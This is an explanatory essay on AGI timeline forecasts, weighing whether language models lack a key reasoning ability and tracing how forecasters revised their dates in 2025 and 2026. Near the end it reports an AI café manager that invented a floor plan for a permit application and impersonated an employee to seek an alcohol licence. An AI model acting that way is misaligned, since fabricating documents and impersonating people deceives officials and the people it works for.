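Alexander's estimate is for a single discovery. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that AGI probably needs several. He sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of the necessary ideas, and no reason to expect an architecture to contain them by luck. He concludes that a forecast should spread its probability over a long period. He gives the leading companies' current line of work less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030.

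His definition of AGI is demanding. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he reserves the term for systems that could change the world as much as humanity has, and in the same way, by learning how to figure things out. In the dialogue, he stresses forming ideas oneself instead of copying them. He says a child works out what a chair is largely alone and only later attaches the word to it, whereas a language model gets the concept from human text. That text mostly leaves out the false starts that led to people's ideas.

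The wait would probably be much longer if AGI needed several missing methods. Suppose it needs two, each as big an advance as the transformer, and researchers look for both at once. If the two searches are independent, the chance of finding both within t years is (t/(t + 9))². The median wait is then about 22 years instead of nine, and the chance of success within three years falls from 25% to about 6%. With three methods, the median is about 35 years. The wait would be longer if researchers could recognize the need for one method only after finding another, but shorter if a single insight met several of the needs.

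An attendee at a live debate between the two men compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. An optimist can suggest a fix for each shortcoming a critic names, but should expect further shortcomings that nobody has named yet. Demski replied that companies can keep trying until they succeed, because they lose only time and money when an attempt to make a model more capable fails. He also thinks they can leave many shortcomings alone, as long as AI gets good enough at AI research to help fix the rest.

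Byrnes also expects a long search, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is the human brain, which has learned everything from farming to rocketry with a design that fits in a small genome. He guesses that the next approach is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. Once it does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence within two years, after no more than about 30 person-years of further work. If he is right, forecasters need to add hardly any time for scaling up.

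Despite his doubts about language models, he is also not confident that AGI is far away. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he calls 10 or 20 years "more than enough time" to invent, refine and scale up new techniques, given how much the field changed over the previous 10 or 20 years.

### Whether money and AI can shorten the search

Demski argues that the search would be short, partly because of the companies' record. They added chat training in 2022 and reasoning-focused training in 2024, when making models larger was no longer enough. He expects such changes to come faster as AI takes over routine research and leaves people more time to think.

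Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI will speed up the search somewhat but doubts that it will more than double the pace. He thinks the ideas he has in mind come to most researchers once in a lifetime, if at all, and that giving researchers more free time doesn't produce proportionally more of them. He also thinks the companies are mostly working on something else. Byrnes groups language models with earlier research tools, such as programming libraries and search engines.

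METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but that estimate concerns well-specified tasks and may not apply to the search for a new method. If that search also went twice as fast from now on, the median wait for a successor to the transformer would fall from nine years to four and a half.

Demski notes, however, that spending on computing power may falter after 2028 and can't keep growing at its present rate beyond 2030 without something extreme happening. A limit that takes until the mid-2030s to overcome would therefore both postpone AGI and push the work into a period when computing power grows more slowly.

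### A worked example

A forecaster who is unsure whether the limit is real can combine two forecasts, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that without the limit, the chance of AGI within t years is t/(t + 5), which has a median of five years. With the limit, suppose AGI needs a new method, which takes a median of nine years to find (a = 9), and then two years of scaling up. The chance of AGI is then zero for the first two years and (t − 2)/(t + 7) after that, with a median of 11 years.

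If the forecaster gives the limit a credence of c, the combined chance for t above 2 is

(1 − c) × t/(t + 5) + c × (t − 2)/(t + 7).

The table shows the median wait for AGI in years. The column for a = 9 uses this formula, and the other columns differ only in the length of the search.

| Credence in the limit | Search twice as fast (a = 4.5) | a = 9 | a = 20 | Two methods, a = 9 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
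| 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 9.7 | 17.2 | 19.0 |
| 100% | 6.5 | 11.0 | 22.0 | 23.7 |

At a credence of 20% that language models won't be enough, the length of the search for a new method hardly matters, because no search is probably needed. At 80%, the median ranges from about six years to 19, depending on how long the search takes. Benson-Tilsen and Alexander's disagreement about how long discoveries take therefore matters mainly to people who are fairly sure that language models won't be enough.

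The credence has to be the probability that three of the argument's premises all hold: the limit is real, AGI needs what it blocks, and scale, training and harnesses won't remove it. A forecaster who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should use a credence of 34%. With a = 9, that moves the median from 5 years to about 6.9 years.

The limit lowers the probability of AGI proportionally more for early dates than for later ones. The chance of AGI within three years is 37.5% if there is no limit, 24% if there is a 50% chance that the limit is real, and 10% if the limit is certain.

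A forecaster's credence in the limit should also change as time passes. If it starts at 50% and AGI hasn't arrived after five years, it should rise to 60%, because the chance of no AGI by then was 75% with the limit and only 50% without it. Demski reasons the same way when he says an uneventful 2030 would count against deep learning.

### Counting a delay only once

The example works only if the first forecast leaves out the limit. Forecasts based on trend lines often include part of the delay already. Suppose an index of AI ability rose 60 points in six years, including two years of stalls while companies looked for ways around some obstacle. The trend is 10 points a year. If AGI is another 60 points away, the trend puts it six years off, and those six years already include about two years of stalls. A forecaster who adds two years for the next obstacle counts that delay twice.

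METR's time-horizon trend goes back to models from 2019, so it already includes fixes of this kind, such as chat training, reasoning-focused training and better harnesses. If trained note-taking would solve the remaining problem, the trend allows for it, and the forecaster should add no extra time. But the data include no change as big as replacing the transformer, so a separate allowance is reasonable if AGI needs the kind of new learning algorithm Byrnes expects.

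Alexander would add little time to a forecast even if a method is missing. He says new methods have historically let scaling continue after old ones stopped giving good returns. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, and then progress resuming from the same point at the same rate. The existing trend could therefore give the right date even if language models never become AGI.

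This assumes the new method can build on what language models already do. Byrnes expects it to start from nothing and look unimpressive beside them until shortly before it overtakes them. If he is right, today's trend is almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thinks companies would combine an early version with language models, so its gains would blend into the existing trend. The gains from reasoning-focused training blended in this way in 2024, but that training was added to the transformer, so it is a weak precedent for a method that replaces the transformer.

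## How forecasters have weighed the claim

Forecasters who extrapolate trends usually treat the limits of language models as one of several sources of doubt. Forecasts in a few essays from 2024 and 2025 were based mainly on those limits, and enough time has passed to check some of their predictions.

### The "Timeline Crux" estimates

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, from June 2024, defined general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, in unfamiliar situations. If language models lacked this ability, and neither scale nor extra software supplied it, the author thought at least one significant breakthrough stood between them and dangerous AGI, since an AI that couldn't plan simple tasks could hardly carry out a coup. If no such barrier existed, Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027 became much more plausible.

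The essay never converted the missing breakthrough into a number of years. It gave these probabilities instead:

| Outcome | Probability, June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Language models keep improving at Blocksworld and ARC as they get larger | 75% |
| Language models alone reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4), with Python and repeated attempts, reaches 85% on ARC | 60% |
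| The generation after that reaches 85% with the same help | 75% |
| The current architecture, with tools, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% |

The author was so unsure of the last estimate that they refused to bet on either side of it. Taken at face value, it leaves a 35% chance that the current architecture never gets that far, for whatever reason. In the earlier worked example, where the median search for a new method takes nine years, a 35% credence in the limit adds about two years to a five-year median. So even the essay that called the limit a crux for timelines implied a fairly modest delay.

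Four months later, the author added a note saying that o1-preview's results on Blocksworld, both plain and disguised, should make readers significantly more confident that language models can reason generally. The author revised the probabilities in a follow-up post.

In a review 18 months after publication, the author still thought the question had strong implications for timelines, but also thought the evidence for general reasoning had become much stronger. According to the review, essentially all of the specific evidence that had seemed most convincing in June 2024 no longer held for the leading models four months later.

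That slightly overstates how well the models did. o1-preview still failed many of the disguised and longer Blocksworld problems, and o3 didn't pass 85% on ARC until December, six months after the essay. (A closed model like o3 could not win the prize, but the result was close to one the author had thought only 10% likely.) But some of the original evidence was also weak. A commenter found quite a few errors in the scheduling study the essay relied on, and the disguised Blocksworld problems used phrases such as one object "feasting" another, which conflict with the ordinary English that language models are trained on.

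According to the review, when sceptics name a specific missing ability, the next generation of models usually has it. That is a good reason to distrust a forecast that depends on one failed test. It is weaker evidence about abilities that nobody knows how to test, since companies find it hard to train for something they can't measure. In the author's later experiments, language models could work out the rules of small, invented scientific domains, but only up to a certain complexity and not very reliably.

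### Harth's 15 years

Harth did attach a date to the claim, in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*. He divides intellectual work between two parts of the mind: thought generation, which unconsciously produces ideas, and thought assessment, in which a person deliberately mulls an idea over and perhaps realises it was worse than it first seemed.

Harth thinks language models went from subhuman to superhuman at generating thoughts within a few years, but have no specialised machinery for assessing them. Instead, a reasoning model feeds its own output back in. He compares this to a knowledgeable person who says the first thing that comes to mind, hears it, and then says the first thing that comes to mind about that.

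His forecast starts from a guess that the best models of early 2025 could manage about four dependent steps. He expected that reaching ten years' worth of a smart person's thinking would take more than a decade, even without unforeseen obstacles: "Maybe 15 years, I don't know." He admitted that he had made the numbers up, and allowed that sequential reasoning might be a single trick, in which case models could go from four steps to 1,000 in two more years.

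Harth separates three types of sequential reasoning, each a special case of the one above it:

- Type A is any reasoning in dependent steps, including the card puzzle he gave to the models.
- Type B is reasoning whose result is hard to check, such as deciding which neglected problem to work on.
- Type C is inventing a concept that makes a problem easier to think about, such as dietary fibre.

He thought models could do a little of type A, were arguably worse at type B and worse still at type C. He considers new concepts the key to long research projects because people are bad at following long chains of explicit steps, so they pack the steps into concepts. For example, GPT-4o wrote him a two-sentence proof about abelian groups, a kind of algebraic structure. The proof is short because mathematicians had already put nearly all the work into the terms it uses.

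The weakest part of the forecast is its claim about the brain. Harth agreed with a commenter that his estimate depends on people having a lot of specialised machinery for assessing thoughts. If the brain uses much the same machinery for everything, as another commenter believed, assessment may be no harder to train than other skills. Harth's main evidence was that language models make the same kinds of mistakes as inattentive people, and he accepted that readers could reasonably reject his conclusion because of this.

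### Doublings or added steps

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Harth with a different extrapolation. He guessed that AI systems could then do mathematics tasks that take a skilled person about 30 minutes and software tasks that take about an hour. He chose 64 hours as a rough point at which AI might be close to changing things drastically. Going from 30 minutes to 64 hours takes seven doublings, or 3.5 years at six months per doubling. He thought the trend was closer to four months per doubling, which would take 2.3 years. His own median for AGI in a strong sense was about seven years, because he expected progress to be slower than the trend.

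Greenblatt expected that within three to five years AI would succeed at 70% of the tasks that take good software engineers eight hours. If AI fell well short of that, and the trend then put 64-hour tasks N years away, he said he would move his median for AGI to about 3N years away.

Harth thought that difficulty grows exponentially with the length of an argument, so models would gain perhaps one more reliable step every so many months, with no fixed doubling time. Measured by how long people would take, growth would be somewhat faster than linear, because people need more than twice as long for twice as many steps.

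METR's time horizons offer a rough way to compare these expectations. The horizon was 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. The table extends each pattern of growth by six months. Its second row assumes that the time people need for a task grows with the square of the number of steps, which is one possible reading of Harth's view.

| Pattern of growth | 50% time horizon in February 2026 |
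|---|---|
| Same number of minutes added each month | 4 h 45 min |
| Same number of steps added each month | 5 h 50 min |
| Doubling every six months | 6 h |
| Doubling every four months | 8 h 30 min |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h (95% interval 5 to 66 h) |

The measured value is higher than every projection, which favours Greenblatt. But its interval rules out only the straight-line projection, and over six months Harth's view and Greenblatt's more cautious doubling time give almost the same value. The gap widens after that, and by July 2026 a four-month doubling time would give a horizon of about 20 hours, while steadily added steps would give about nine. That month the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, said that the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. His description fits the doubling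 projection better, though it isn't a measured 50% horizon.

Harth's forecast for type A reasoning looks too slow. About six months after his essay, GPT-5 already carried out more than 1,000 very simple steps in one response, which suggests that length alone was not the obstacle he expected.

The measurements can't settle the rest of Harth's case. He told Greenblatt that mathematics and essentially all benchmarks belong to the easiest type of sequential reasoning. METR's time horizons come mostly from well-specified software tasks with a clear result. The shadow evaluation, in which the original authors rejected both AI-written papers, comes closer to testing hard-to-check reasoning and new concepts. The result is what Harth would have predicted, but two papers are too little evidence for a 15-year forecast.

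### Ruthenis on hard-to-check work

Thane Ruthenis relied even more heavily on the difference between answers that are easy to check and those that are hard to check. In *A Bear Case*, from early 2025, he predicted that reasoning-focused training would not generalise meaningfully beyond domains where answers are easy to check. He expected language models trained this way to become reliable tools for fixed kinds of task but to fail outside them.

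His explanation combines every version of the claim except the one about depth. He thinks a model solves problems similar to those it saw solved in training. In a long task, the situation gradually becomes too complex to describe with memorised templates, so an agent loses track of its goal. He expected larger models to have more templates and so to last longer before losing track, but never to overcome the problem.

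Programming agents have since done better than Ruthenis expected. According to Wiblin, after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, programmers shared whole games and apps that it had built from one short prompt, working independently for 10 or 20 hours. However, programming is the kind of work where Ruthenis expected training to succeed, so this is stronger evidence against his account of long tasks than against his prediction about generalisation.

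Mathematics may be a bigger problem for Ruthenis's forecast. He thought longer chains of thought would probably not lead to AI "solving" mathematics, and wrote that if they did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. The machine-checked proofs of November 2026 are the sort of development he had in mind, even if people guided the work. A forecaster who relies on his argument now needs to explain why those proofs don't count against it.

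His dates were never very late. He didn't think many important insights remained to be found, and guessed "5-15 years", or roughly 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt's seven-year median from the same period falls inside that range. The two disagreed sharply about what language models could become, but a policymaker would have had almost the same amount of time to prepare under either forecast.

### Why forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

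Published timelines shortened after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, lengthened in late 2025 and shortened again in 2026. For the late-2025 change, forecasters mostly cited reasons other than a growing belief that language models can't reason.

Two of the forecasters in the table, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. Their milestone, the "automated coder", is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

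| Date | Forecast | Change | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Greenblatt: chance of fully automated AI research and development by the start of 2029 | 25% to about 15% | No large jump in AI's ability to do long tasks |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project: full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later | A better model of how much AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
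| April 2026 | Lifland: automated coder | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| July 2026 | Wiblin: AGI | About a year sooner | Useful agents, revenue, faster research at Anthropic, cheaper reasoning |

Wiblin (2026) described the first two swings in a January article for 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation whose podcast he hosts. After o1 and o3 came out, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI three to five years away, and Dario Amodei expected what he calls a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three years. Many people hoped that training on mathematics and code would also make models good at messier work. Training models to follow instructions had set a precedent by improving them at nearly everything users asked for.

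During 2025 that hope faded. The new models were much better at mathematics, logic and programming, but they still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timeline, because it closed off one route to very rapid progress. Of the reasons for the swing, this uneven progress is the closest to the claim about iterative reasoning. It supports the version of that claim about hard-to-check work and new concepts, but implies nothing about fixed depth, since the models could follow long chains of steps in the subjects they had trained on.

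Wiblin's other main reasons were economic. Like Toby Ord, he attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement to longer and costlier reasoning. He also cited Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as learning to predict text. During reinforcement learning, a model can write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right.

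Both points looked weaker within weeks. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours added an update saying that Ord's estimate rested on limited data from early reasoning models and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. By July, an analysis by Redwood Research had persuaded Wiblin that AI was still completing METR's tasks for about 3% of what people would charge, even though the tasks had become much longer.

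Greenblatt's forecast in August 2025 also had little to do with limits on reasoning. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that he had thought a huge increase in reinforcement learning might produce eight-hour time horizons by then. GPT-5 fell well short of that. He took ten points off his probability of full automation by the start of 2029, but lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. He had mostly stopped expecting a sudden jump, but the steady trend he expected instead was still fast.

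He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's three hours, that rate would have led to a little over six hours by February 2026, about half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. He was cautious about the longer term because an AI can pass tests without being able to do a whole job. He thought that an AI that completed month-long benchmark tasks 80% of the time would probably still need more than a year of further progress to automate research engineering, and longer to automate the rest of AI research. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6%.

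The AI Futures Project moved its dates back further than Greenblatt did, but not mainly because of new evidence about AI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted superhuman coding in 2032, while the model it replaced had predicted 2027 or 2028. The old model assumed that AI would greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate coding, and the new one assumed a smaller speedup. Newspapers covered the change, including The Guardian, which used the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says the coverage contained substantial errors.

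In the December announcement, Kokotajlo dismissed most arguments about the limits of language models and described the previous ten years as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He made exceptions for continual learning and for learning from less data, which he found especially plausible as real limits. Lifland set his own median later than the model's, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. His 90th percentile for automated coding was 2085, more than 50 years after his median. That long tail already allows for a missing method that takes decades to find, though the median barely reflects this possibility.

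### The return to shorter timelines

The mood reversed in December 2025, largely because of Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin says that, as far as he could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. He credits more data, computing power and reinforcement learning, which had lowered the chance of a mistake at each step until it became quicker to give a well-specified task to an agent than to do it by hand. If he is right, many forecasters changed their minds because the error version of the claim had become less convincing, while the concept version was as strong as before.

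The AI Futures Project then shortened its forecasts in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that an automated coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people three years, but he lowered that to one year after seeing Opus 4.6. Both forecasters' median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier.

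Neither of them found this easy to estimate, nor did Greenblatt. Commenting on the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then moved closer to Lifland after thinking more carefully. He said his views weren't very stable.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project tried to depend less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. Its preferred alternative uses coding uplift, U, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. If U − 1 doubles every D months, the time until an automated coder arrives is

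D × log2((U_coder − 1) / (U_now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On these estimates, the uplift in excess of 1 has to grow by a factor of 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. If today's uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo took as a rough lower bound, the factor is 475 and the date moves to spring 2030.

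The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and found that all three methods gave similar dates, which made its members somewhat more confident. But all three depend on current growth continuing in roughly the same way until AI can do the whole job. If coding eventually required an ability that today's models lack, uplift, revenue and time horizons could all keep rising for some time before the problem showed in any of them. The agreement between the methods is therefore weak evidence against such a missing ability.

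Brendan Halstead, third author on the August update, allowed for this kind of surprise by lowering the model's figures, which he thought were too confident. The model gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. All the group's new forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so they leave out any delay from regulation or voluntary pauses. The AI Futures Project listed no newer timelines update on its site as of 24 November 2026.

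Wiblin changed his forecast less. In January 2026, he would have been shocked to see AI research and development fully automated in 2027, but he found 2029 or 2030 plausible. By July he considered 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible, though he still thought there was a real chance that full automation would take until the mid-2030s.

AI's performance at messy work was the only evidence that pushed Wiblin towards later dates. Andon Labs had put an AI manager called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. But it also invented a floor plan for a permit application, impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin counts this as a partial success because many new cafés run by people fail too.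 He says nobody can yet tell whether AI is improving faster at messy tasks or at clean ones.

Wiblin also gave little weight to a mathematical result that might seem to count against the concept version. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. It worked methodically through possible approaches, using techniques already in the literature. He said he would be more impressed by a sudden insight that made a problem look completely different. Training doesn't directly reward such insights, so they might indicate deeper understanding that would carry over to other kinds of research.

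He says people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and those who think it is 15 to 25 years away disagree on several main points, including how well skills carry over from checkable to uncheckable work. Another is whether today's models lack abilities that current training can't easily provide, such as original insight or learning from a few examples. Both points concern the parts of Harth's argument that the time horizons did not test.

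### What surveys asked

In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the experts doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The question was about a method rather than a date, so someone who expects one more breakthrough in 2028 and someone who expects AGI in 2100 could both have given that answer.

Surveys that do ask for dates get very different answers depending on the wording. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The AI Futures Project cites two median dates for AGI from this survey, 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.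 The survey also predates reasoning models, so its dates don't reflect researchers' views of them.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system, and they can change their answers at any time. Between early 2025 and early 2026, their forecast moved from July 2031 to November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. That matches the more pessimistic mood of late 2025, but the dates alone can't show whether forecasters had come to doubt the architecture, the economics or something else. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combination of several prediction markets and Metaculus questions with a median of 2030. Forecasts made at about the same time can differ by years because they answer different questions.

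### Where the best-known sceptics stand

Chollet and Mike Knoop, who launched the ARC prize with him, predicted that approaches based on language models would stall far below the winning mark of 85% on the first set of puzzles. That prediction has clearly failed. The 18-month review of *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* notes that Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed the mark with little fanfare. Chollet could reply that newer models reason at length before answering, unlike the systems he criticised in 2024. That would preserve his point about the older models, but it would also mean that a change he considered fundamental took less than a year.

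Karpathy changed his mind sharply in late 2025 about how useful AI agents are for programming. In October he called agents "slop" and said it would take about a decade to make them work. Two months later he compared coding agents to a powerful alien tool and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin presents this as a complete reversal, but the quotation gives no new date for AGI. Karpathy's praise for coding agents is also consistent with his view that continual learning needs several more big papers.

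LeCun and Marcus have kept their objections to language models while shortening their timelines. Both used to think AI that could replace a human worker was decades away, if it was coming at all. According to 80,000 Hours, the policy researcher Helen Toner reported in 2025 that they now expected it in about ten years, or around 2035. In January 2026 Lifland's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was also 2035, although his forecasts start from the trend lines that LeCun and Marcus distrust.
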